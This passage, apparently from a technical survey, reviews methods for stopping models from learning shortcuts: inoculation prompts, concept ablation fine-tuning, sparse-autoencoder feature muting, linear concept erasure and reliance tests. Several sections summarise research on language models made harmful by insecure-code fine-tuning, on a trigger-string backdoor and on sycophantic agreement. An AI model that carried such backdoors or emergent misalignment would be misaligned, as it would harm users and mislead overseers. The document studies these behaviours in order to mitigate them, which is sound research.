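The loss is lowest when the total weight on the background is 2.94, so training sets w_b to 2.94 − q. When the developer removes the prompt, only w_b remains.

| Effect of the training prompt | q | Background weight without the prompt | Accuracy when backgrounds are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.94 | 5% |
| Weak | 0.5 | 2.44 | 5% |
| Moderate | 1.5 | 1.44 | 90% |
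| Full | 2.94 | 0 | 90% |

Like the biased model in a product of experts, the prompt accounts for the shortcut only during training. The calculation assumes that training doesn't change the effect of the prompt, which may not hold in a real network.

If this explanation is right, prompts that bring out the shortcut more strongly before training should protect the model better. For the restaurant reviews, Wichers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how much a prompt made the model rely on the shortcut before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests, on cheating in code, agreeing with wrong answers and writing hostile replies.

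A developer can use this to choose a prompt without test data in which the shortcut fails. However, the correlations include neutral and unrelated instructions as well as the inoculation prompts. Part of the 0.90 may therefore reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts, and the correlation may be less useful for choosing the best of several good prompts.

Some results don't fit so well. None of the cheating prompts made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training, yet they still reduced its cheating afterwards. This model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and perhaps it learned to do so during fine-tuning. Mixtral didn't cheat after seeing an example of a cheating solution in its prompt, but the example still worked well as an inoculation.

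Tan and colleagues tested the explanation in another way. They first taught a model to answer in capital letters when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on such an association protected the model only after it had learned the association. The wording was the same before and after, so the difference must come from how the model had learned to respond to it.

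### Wrong concepts and small changes in wording

The instruction has to name the right shortcut. In the restaurant experiment, the prompts worked much worse when Wichers and colleagues replaced "ambiance" in them with "food" or "shoe size". Among the prompts that named ambiance, those that said exactly which reviews to score higher worked better than vague ones.

Tan and colleagues found the same with models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which can start to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Telling the model during training that it was malicious, or that its code often had subtle errors, largely prevented this. Neither a prompt with very similar wording that didn't mention the errors nor a meaningless string of characters had this effect.

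A developer may not need to know every detail, though. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular string appeared in the user's message. A training prompt that mentioned "an unusual token", without specifying which one, made the string much less effective at triggering the misbehavior.

Small changes in wording can matter even when the meaning seems the same. In one test by Wichers and colleagues, users proposed solutions to maths problems. The solutions in the training data were always correct, so the model learned to agree with wrong ones too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Most instructions to praise the user did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong solutions, although they made it praise users less.

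These failures make it risky to choose a prompt by its meaning alone. Measuring how strongly each candidate prompt brings out the shortcut can rule out the worst ones. But in the maths test, three prompts brought out a lot of agreement and still protected the model poorly.

### Selective learning and its side effects

When two properties always occur together in training, the choice of inoculation prompt can determine which one the model carries over to new questions. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but often in capitals. When the same training answers were paired with a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

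The separation wasn't perfect, because the prompt about Spanish also weakened GPT-4.1's use of capitals. This didn't happen with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Developers can also apply the method to part of a dataset. When half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, adding the prompt only to the Spanish half produced a model that answered in French. This could help when developers know which data source contains the shortcut.

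A developer may also add an inoculation prompt to data that turn out not to contain the shortcut. Wichers and colleagues did this and found no significant loss in performance on the main tasks. But on the data for writing replies to online posts, the model became worse at following instructions in general.

The inoculated model may also still show the unwanted behaviour when given other prompts. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against the effects of insecure code, but the prompt "You write insecure code" could still make it give harmful answers on other topics, although that sentence had not appeared in training. A restaurant classifier might similarly return to using ambiance if a user's prompt mentioned it. A developer who can't control the prompts at test time may therefore prefer to remove the concept from the model's internal representation.

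## Removing a concept from a model's internal representation

A developer can remove a concept from inside a model by editing the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes from an input, so that later layers no longer receive the concept.

### Concepts as directions

The activations of a layer with d neurons form a point h in a space with d dimensions. A concept corresponds to a direction in this space if changing the concept moves the point along that direction. If v is an arrow of length 1 pointing that way, the dot product h · v measures how far the point lies along it, and *projection* removes that part:

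$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

Suppose a layer of the bird classifier has two neurons. A waterbird's shape adds (1, 0) to the activations, and a landbird's shape subtracts it. Water adds v = (0.6, 0.8), and land subtracts it.

| Image | Activations h | h · v | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Waterbird on land | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.4 | (0.64, −0.48) |
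| Landbird on water | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | (−0.64, 0.48) |
| Landbird on land | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | (−0.64, 0.48) |

After projection, the background makes no difference and the two kinds of bird remain separate. Switching off one neuron wouldn't have achieved this, because both neurons respond to the background. The projection also removes some of the difference in shape, reducing the distance between the two shapes from 2 to 1.6, because the shape direction is not perpendicular to v. If the two directions were nearly parallel, removing the background would remove almost all of the difference in shape as well.

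Real concepts only partly fit this description. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), projecting out one direction per concept removed an average of 66.3% of the separation that the concept produced in a language model's activations, while projecting out random directions removed almost none. The average covers 472 concept-model combinations and excludes those where the projection didn't reduce the separation.

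### Concept ablation fine-tuning

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, use projection to control what a language model learns. Their method, *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), has four steps:

1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations.
2. Have a person or another model judge which ones represent unwanted concepts.
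3. Fine-tune the model while projecting those directions out.
4. Remove the projection and use the model normally.

Two methods can find candidate directions to remove. The first is to fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, subtract the original model's activations from the copy's, and compute the *principal components*, the directions along which these differences vary most. The second is to use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Each direction, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognizable thing, so a person can often name it by reading the texts that activate it most.

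Neither method needs examples where the shortcut fails. The texts come from the training data or from the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts.

The bird classifier shows why the effect can last after step 4. During training, a last layer with weights w outputs w · h′, so the gradient for w has no component along v. Training therefore can't change how strongly w responds to the background. If that response starts at zero, it is still zero when the developer removes the projection. But if the classifier already relied on the background before fine-tuning, CAFT leaves that reliance in place.

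### Cues that are present in every training example

The CAFT paper tests the method on two multiple-choice tasks in which the spurious cue matches the answer in all of the training data. In the gender task, the model must choose the pronoun that fits a sentence grammatically and ignore a correlation between gender and profession. In the double multiple-choice task, the model is given two questions at once, for example one about sport and one about sentiment, and must learn to answer one and ignore the other. The test data reverse the correlation. Because no training example breaks the correlation, importance weights are again undefined.

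*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025, workshop version) reports that removing SAE features eliminated the spurious correlation in the gender task. In the double multiple-choice task, the method succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios.

In the later paper, ordinary fine-tuning generalized wrongly on the gender task and on most of the double multiple-choice settings. CAFT raised test accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE features worked better than principal components. CAFT failed, for example, when questions about subject-verb agreement were paired with questions about pronouns. kh4dien and colleagues found it hard to isolate separate features for these closely related grammatical concepts.

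### Insecure code without harmful answers

The third test used models fine-tuned to write insecure code, as in Tan and colleagues' inoculation experiments, and measured their harmful answers on unrelated topics. Some of the directions that people marked as unwanted responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. In this test, projecting out principal components worked better than projecting out SAE features, reducing harmful answers 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6-fold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

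Limiting how much a model learns would also reduce harmful answers. To rule out this explanation for CAFT's results, kh4dien and colleagues trained ordinary models on fewer examples. The CAFT models gave far fewer harmful answers than these models for the same amount of insecure code. Directions chosen by people also worked better than random directions or the highest-ranked ones. Automated judges saved time but were less reliable than people.

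*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a similar control for a model trained on clinical text. Blocking SAE features related to recording artefacts improved its predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

The cost to the main task is less clear. The abstract of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* puts the reduction in harmful answers at tenfold, with no loss of performance on the training task. But a table in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* shows a loss of seven to nine points on the Qwen model:

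| Training method | Harmful answers | Insecure code on request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The CAFT rows lack the second measure of harmful answers that the other rows have, so they may come from the original experiments and may not be strictly comparable with the others.

### Switching off features in a trained classifier

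CAFT developed from a method that edits a classifier after training. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse was female, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

They used SAEs to write the activations x inside the model as

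$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how strongly the input activates it, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Setting f_i to zero changes the loss m by approximately

$$-f_i\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

They used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten steps between zero and f_i, and found 67 features with a large effect on the classifier. They inspected the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language. They switched those 55 off and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biographies.

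The table gives results on test biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained again | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
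| 55 features off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by human judgment worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels from balanced data. Single neurons were much less useful because hardly any had a recognizable meaning. The second round of training resembles the later CAFT method, since the classifier learns from the same biased data without access to the unwanted features.

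Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, and the SAEs left 1–15% of the variation in its activations unexplained. A person inspecting the features would not see a gender cue in that remainder. A similar test using profession and gender is now a benchmark for SAEs, although *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the score depends on how the benchmark trains its classifier.

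### Muting features in medical images

Hospitals may be unable to retrain a diagnostic model or label much new data. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) address this in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before its last layer. Without needing to interpret the autoencoder's features, they compute each feature's correlation with the presence of the shortcut in a few labelled images, set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, and pass the reconstructed activations to the last layer.

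They compared this with retraining the last layer on the same labelled images. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images per group.

| Data and network | Original | Muting, 25 | Retraining, 25 | Muting, 200 | Retraining, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
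| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

Muting is most useful when labels are few and the network represents the shortcut separately. On the skin lesions, ResNet-50 did almost as well (74.3%) when all the labelled images showed harmless lesions, some with a coloured patch and some without. On Waterbirds, AlexNet did better with retraining, reaching 72.1% when trained on 200 images from each group.

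### How a probe can find the wrong direction

Another way to find a direction is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. The developer then projects out the direction the probe uses. However, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the probe can also use core features correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly.

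Suppose one neuron records the bird as +1 or −1, and a second records the background, positive for water and negative for land. The second neuron's value is ±1 for faint backgrounds and ±3 for clear ones, and all the exceptions happen to have clear backgrounds. The second neuron alone always identifies the background. However, common training losses favour the boundary that stays furthest from the nearest example. That distance is 1 for a probe that uses only the second neuron and 1.41 for a probe that weights both neurons equally. The probe therefore learns the direction (1, 1), and projecting it out has these effects:

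| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, faint water | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Waterbird, clear water | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Waterbird, clear land | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A classifier that used only the first neuron would have classified all three images correctly. After the projection, it can't classify the first, labels the second a landbird, and is right only about the third. The removal has made the classifier depend on the background, which it previously ignored.

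If removal is incomplete, researchers can train another probe on the projected activations and repeat the projection. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, later steps can't repair the damage done by the first and may eventually erase everything.

The experiments started with classifiers that didn't use the concept, so a good removal method would have left them unchanged. On language inference, with negation as the concept, repeated projection reduced accuracy to chance whenever negation was correlated with the label. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early wasn't safe either. On artificial text where concept and label agreed 80% of the time, the classifier already relied more on the concept than before by the time its accuracy started to drop.

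*Adversarial removal*, which trains a network so that a probe on its activations fails, had a related problem. It reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation in language inference, and it did not significantly reduce reliance on the spurious feature in the other three datasets. The probe's accuracy can't show whether removal has succeeded. If the background matches the bird 95% of the time, a probe can predict the background with 95% accuracy from a representation of the bird alone.

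Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that a removal method leaves a clean classifier clean. They also propose a score for any classifier f:

$$\psi(f) = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_f(S_{\min})}{\text{Acc}^*(S_{\min})} \right|$$

S_min contains the examples that go against the correlation. Acc* is the accuracy on S_min of a classifier trained on data where the concept doesn't vary.

Better data or human judgment can reduce the problem. When Ahsan and colleagues use only harmless lesions, for instance, no feature can correlate with the patch merely because it indicates cancer. CAFT relies on people to recognize what a direction means, but a sensibly named direction can still carry other information. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that SAE features for gender in photographs of faces also captured traits such as hair, so projecting them out harmed the main task. The paper's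 remedy is to subtract the features for one gender from those for the other, which cancels what they share.

### Exact linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, remove a concept without training a probe. They prove that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. "No better" here refers to the average of any convex loss, such as the logistic loss. Their formula makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance:

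$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\, \big(x - \mathbb{E}[x]\big)$$

W rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction. P projects the rescaled activations onto the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a steering direction is a special case of this method for activations that already have zero mean and equal variance in every direction.

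Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

The 1,000-image bird example shows how a concept can survive exact linear erasure. Let two neurons record the shape cue x_s and the background x_b, each +1 or −1. Because the cues are correlated, x_s averages 0.72 on water and −0.72 on land. Making the averages equal therefore requires changing the shape information too, and LEACE leaves only the number

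$$x_s - 0.72\, x_b$$

For a waterbird's shape, this is 0.28 on water and 1.72 on land. For a landbird's shape, it is −1.72 on water and −0.28 on land. The average is zero on each background, as the theorem requires. A linear last layer trained on this number would use the shape and be 90% accurate on any mix of backgrounds. But the four values are all different, so a nonlinear layer could recover both the shape and the background exactly, and training it with ERM would again make it rely on the background.

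Even the rule "above zero means water" identifies the background in 86% of the images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the scores the rule gets wrong are much further from zero than those it gets right, and add more to the loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise warns that a linear score can rank examples by the concept even when the averages are equal, and that nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept.

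That paper also distinguishes erasing a concept over the whole dataset from erasing it separately within each class of the main task. This choice resembles the one between marginal and conditional independence penalties. In the bird example, erasing within classes removes x_b and leaves x_s intact, because the cues are independent given the label. A third method, SPLINCE, erases over the whole dataset but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. In the bird example, it would only rescale the one number that LEACE leaves.

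### When further training restores the concept

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer of several language models to remove information about parts of speech. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect, so the model evidently depended on linear information about grammar. The models were already trained, and Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained with a concept removed in this way would learn to represent it nonlinearly.

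Later experiments show that training can get around a block, though not necessarily in a nonlinear way. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized SAE features linked to harmful answers during fine-tuning. This worked for one pass through the data, but the harmful answers returned with longer training. Replacing some of the fine-tuned model's activations with those of the original model suggested that the blocked features covered only part of the concept at that layer.

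*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* describes a similar failure on insecure code. With a direction found from labelled answers, 0.6% of the model's answers were harmful after one pass and 3.3% after two. The paper also objects to projecting activations at all, since the pretrained model may need the concept for legitimate parts of the task. Its own method leaves the activations alone and removes part of each weight gradient g:

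$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u v^\top \rangle\, u v^\top$$

Here u and v are the output and input directions along which ordinary fine-tuning changes a weight matrix most. The model can still use what it has already learned about the concept, but training can't strengthen the connection from v to u.

With this method, the model gave no harmful answers after two or three passes and wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time after three. The comparison was closer for a smaller model trained on bad medical advice. The gradient method reduced harmful answers on general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, compared with 1.3% for a CAFT-style projection. But the projected model followed the trained style better on medical questions, scoring 2.85 out of 5 compared with 2.28 for the gradient method.

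Even blocking a concept perfectly doesn't determine what the model learns instead. kh4dien and colleagues point out that the model may adopt another unwanted rule that nobody anticipated. For example, a bird classifier that can no longer use the background could still rely on a photographer's watermark.

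## Testing whether the steering worked and where it fails

Accuracy on data like the training set can't show whether a classifier has switched to the bird's shape or to another shortcut, so a developer needs tests that distinguish the two.

### Accuracy on rare groups and reversed data

Worst-group accuracy is precise only if the test set has enough images of every group. A test set of 1,000 images with the same proportions as the bird training data would contain only 25 waterbirds on land. If the classifier gets 90% of them right, the standard error of that accuracy is 6 percentage points.

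The measure also covers only the groups that the developer recorded, so a classifier that relies on an unrecorded watermark can still do well on every combination of bird and background. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier relies on the background, because waterbirds on land may be hard to recognize for another reason, such as grass hiding their feet.

Another common test uses data with the opposite correlation. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is A on images whose background matches the label and B on the rest. If the background matches in a share q of the test images, overall accuracy is

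$$qA + (1-q)B$$

With q = 0.05, the background rule scores 5% and the shape rule scores 90%. But a rule that always gives the opposite of the background's label scores 95%, which beats the shape rule. Overcorrection can produce such a rule, as happens with the debiased focal loss in the bird example when γ = 2. Testing at several values of q reveals the problem, because the opposite rule's accuracy falls as q rises, while the shape rule's stays at 90%.

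Reversed test data may also fail to separate good methods from bad ones if the training correlation was weak. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several methods on test data where the two attributes coincided only 5% of the time. On images of digits, no method did much better than the baseline until the attributes coincided more than 85% of the time in training. At 95%, most methods improved the ranking of positive over negative cases by about 5–10 points.

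### Edits with a matched control

Editing one feature and rerunning the classifier is a more direct test of reliance. It can detect large effects that an input gradient misses, but the edit may damage the image in other ways.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Researchers had found that image networks lose more accuracy when an edit suppresses shape than when one suppresses texture. This suggested that the networks relied more on shape, but the shape edit may have destroyed more information about the object.

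Jiang and colleagues estimate the damage separately. They calculate a fixed set of handcrafted features for every image and divide the variation between categories by the variation within them. If J is this ratio, the damage is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

A fall in J from 2.0 to 1.5 would give a damage score of 0.25. The study then compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with a grid distortion that disrupts shape. At similar damage scores, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests they relied more on texture. However, the earlier work had used patch shuffling to suppress shape, so matching the damage may not fully explain the reversal.

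A control edit is a simpler way to account for damage. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, use one to measure reliance in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For model f and cue j, reliance is

$$R_{fj} = \Pr\big[\hat{y}_f(x_j^{\neq}) \neq y^{\neq}\big] - \Pr\big[\hat{y}_f(x_j^{=}) \neq y^{=}\big]$$

The first term is the error rate after an edit that makes the cue suggest the wrong answer. The second is the error rate after a control edit that doesn't mislead. y≠ and y= are the correct answers for the two edited images, and ŷ is the model's answer. In practice, Mohammad and Younis use the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer instead of counting errors.

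For the bird classifier, the misleading edit could paste each bird onto the background that usually goes with the other label, and the control could paste it onto a new background of its usual kind. The background rule is always wrong after the misleading edit and always right after the control, so its reliance is 1. The shape rule is wrong 10% of the time after both, so its reliance is 0. If rough pasting raised the shape rule's error rate to 18% after both edits, its reliance would still be 0.

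To test reliance on scene context, Mohammad and Younis erase an object from a photograph, leave the objects that usually appear with it, and ask whether the erased object is there. As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent. To test reliance on text, they paste in a false statement that a visible object is absent, and use a true statement that it is present as the control.

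The control must resemble the main edit. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a test for shortcuts used minor pixel changes as controls and wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. With placebo edits as the controls, it confirmed none.

The formula also measures net error, so opposite effects can cancel. The classifier that misclassifies birds on the far left when the background is water, and birds on the far right when it is land, has a measured reliance of 0 even though the background affects its answers. Recording how often individual answers change with the background would reveal this.

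### Choosing a model by its reliance

Mohammad and Younis use reliance to choose a model for a new set of images without running every candidate on it. Their score is

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}_f = \mathcal{E}_f(0) + \sum_j R_{fj}\, \hat{d}_j$$

The first term is the model's error on ordinary labelled questions, and d_j is the estimated share of new questions on which cue j misleads. Suppose one model has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 0.30 on the cue, while another has 10% and 0.05. The first model has the lower score only if the cue misleads on less than 20% of new questions.

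In tests fixed in advance, 80% of the questions were misleading. Choosing a model by this score instead of ordinary error lowered the selected model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on new images from two collections, Objects365 and OpenImages. On a third collection, COCO, the models chosen by the two measures did about equally well, contrary to the prediction. Most candidate models answered the misleading COCO questions correctly, so there was little to gain from choosing by the score.

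The method needs 650 to 1,200 labelled images from each collection to calibrate the detector that estimates d. It also assumes that the effects of different cues add together. Among 18 models, those that relied more on scene context did not tend to rely more on text, so a developer has to measure reliance on each cue separately.

### Checking whether a text classifier uses a pattern

A word can predict the label in a dataset without affecting a particular classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, therefore test the data and the model separately. Their method has four steps:

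1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it predicts. The pattern passes if the classifier gives the predicted label more often there than when the pattern is absent.
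4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. A second language model checks the meaning, and the code checks that the pattern is gone.

The last step measures the change in the probability of the label k that the pattern predicts:

$$\Delta p = p_\theta(k \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p_\theta(k \mid x)$$

The method concludes that the classifier uses the pattern if the average change is negative, large enough and statistically significant.

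For natural language inference, the first two steps found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. The full check confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One of the strongest patterns in the data combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten, but the full check didn't confirm it for either model.

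On film reviews, the check confirmed none of the 13 sentiment words that appeared often enough to test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the label. But a rewrite that removes "wonderful" has to keep the review positive, presumably by using other positive words. The result therefore shows only that the classifier doesn't need one particular word, and it may still rely on other sentiment words.

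The edits are also imperfect. In a manual check, 94 of 100 accepted rewrites kept the correct label. When several patterns occurred in the same text, the method usually removed them together, so the measured change can overstate each pattern's effect.

### When a cue persists inside the network

A classifier can do well on the rare groups while the background still shifts its predictions. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested for this by running a classifier on pairs of images, one with a cue and one without. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location in the image with the cue with those from the image without it, then ran the remaining layers.

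If z is the classifier's score for the original prediction, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes at layer l is

$$W_l = \frac{z(\text{with cue}) - z(\text{replaced at } l)}{z(\text{with cue}) - z(\text{without cue})}$$

Suppose the score is 6 with a lake and 2 without it. If replacing the lake's activations lowers the score to 3, the replacement has removed 75% of the lake's effect. If the score falls only to 5.6, the replacement has removed 10%.

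In early layers, the replacement removed most of the cue's effect. In 86–93% of the image pairs, it stopped working at a later layer, typically 57–66% of the way through the network, and did not recover. By then, the effect had spread to other positions. In Waterbirds, the cue is everything except the bird, so the activations at the bird's position must carry information about the background.

The finding applies only to local replacement, so correcting the whole layer might still remove the cue. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also found that shortcuts are spread throughout the network, with early layers mostly adding spurious features and later layers mostly losing core features. Correcting a single layer may therefore not be enough.

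Wang and Lu propose *Evidence Reset*, which trains a small network to choose a layer for each image where the cue's effect has not yet spread too far. A second network then fills in what the activations would have been without the cue. The method needs a mask of the cue for every new image.

They also report a *cue residual*, the distance between a method's prediction and the prediction without the cue, divided by the original distance. They tested it on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) in which the background and a second object both correlate with the type of car.

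| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, cue residual | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, cue residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| Just Train Twice | 88.2% | 0.68 | 65.0% | 0.74 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Cue removed from the image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

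Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 15 points but left a residual of 0.64. By the paper's definition, an uncorrected classifier should have a residual of exactly 1. The ERM residuals differ from 1, so Wang and Lu seem to have calculated the residual somewhat differently for methods that don't edit activations. The contrast with Evidence Reset is large, but the exact values are hard to interpret.

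### A second shortcut takes over

None of these tests will detect a shortcut that nobody thought to test for. Suppose the bird images also have a watermark that matches the label in 93% of images and, given the label, is independent of the background and shape. Its log-odds are ln(0.93/0.07) = 2.59, between the background's 2.94 and the shape's 2.20.

No single cue outweighs the other two combined, so ERM predicts whichever label at least two cues support. If the developer reweights the data to neutralize the background, only the watermark and the shape remain. The watermark has the larger weight (2.59 versus 2.20), so the classifier predicts the label it supports whenever the two cues disagree.

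| Which spurious cues mislead | Share of training images | Accuracy with ERM | Accuracy after neutralizing the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.35% | 100% | 100% |
| Background only | 4.65% | 90% | 100% |
| Watermark only | 6.65% | 90% | 0% |
| Both | 0.35% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who tests only for the background would think the correction had worked, because accuracy on birds with an unusual background rises from 84% to 93%. But accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark falls from 86% to zero. Shape and background together had outweighed the watermark, and the correction removed the background's contribution.

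Alavi proves a general version of this for linear classifiers. Let s be the log-odds of each cue, and consider images in which the core feature points to the correct label. The classifier is right if

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j \in \text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{j \in \text{misleading}} s_j > 0$$

where the sums include only shortcuts that the developer has not neutralized. Neutralizing a helpful shortcut lowers this total and can make it negative. For a bird whose watermark alone misleads, the total falls from 2.55 to −0.39.

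Neutralizing another shortcut never worsens the worst case, in which every remaining shortcut points to the wrong label. The developer may not have to neutralize them all. If the watermark matched the label in only 85% of images, its log-odds would be 1.73, and the shape would outweigh it once the developer had neutralized the background.

Experiments with neural networks show the same pattern. Alavi pasted birds onto backgrounds that matched the label 95% of the time and added a watermark that matched it 90% of the time. Training on edited backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark didn't match the label. Training on edited watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background didn't match. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with edited backgrounds, 85.8% with edited watermarks and 98.2% with both.

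The losses were much larger when the core feature was harder to learn. In a test on cat and dog images, Alavi added four shortcuts, including a coloured border and a corner patch. When neutralizing one shortcut removed support the classifier needed against another, accuracy fell by an average of 33 points.

Just Train Twice, a standard method, had a similar result on UrbanCars. In Alavi's experiments, it eliminated the accuracy loss from unusual backgrounds but increased the loss from an unusual second object to 16.4 points.

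Several shortcuts can also mask each other's effects in a test. In the bird example with a watermark, swapping the background changes ERM's answer only when the watermark and shape disagree, which happens in 16% of images, but it changes the log-odds by 5.89 every time. When Alavi used eight shortcuts, a test that counted changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, while a test based on the size of the change found all eight.

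### Naming the wrong feature

A developer can also be wrong about which feature is spurious. Suppose someone working with the original two-cue bird data records shape as the nuisance variable. Images with a matching shape then get a weight of 0.5/0.90 = 0.56, and those with a misleading shape get 0.5/0.10 = 5. In the weighted data, shape matches the label half the time but background still matches it 95% of the time, so the classifier learns to classify by background.

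The mistaken correction makes the outcome no worse on these data, because ERM already gave the same answers, but it lowers accuracy when ERM would have worked. If the background matched the label in only 75% of images, ERM would use the shape and be 90% accurate on any mix of backgrounds. The mistakenly corrected classifier would use the background and be 75% accurate in training. If the background later matched the label only 25% of the time, its accuracy would fall to 25%.

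If the developer used the same record to define the groups, comparing worst-group accuracy would lead them to choose the wrong classifier with confidence. In the original data, the background rule is 95% accurate for every combination of label and shape, while the correct rule, which follows the shape, gets 0% on birds with a misleading shape. An independent test, such as photographs from another place, could reveal the error.

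Smaller mistakes can matter as well. Alavi studied edits that are supposed to change only a shortcut but sometimes change the core feature while keeping the old label. If the core feature matches the label with probability p, the linear classifier still follows it as long as the share of such edits is below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

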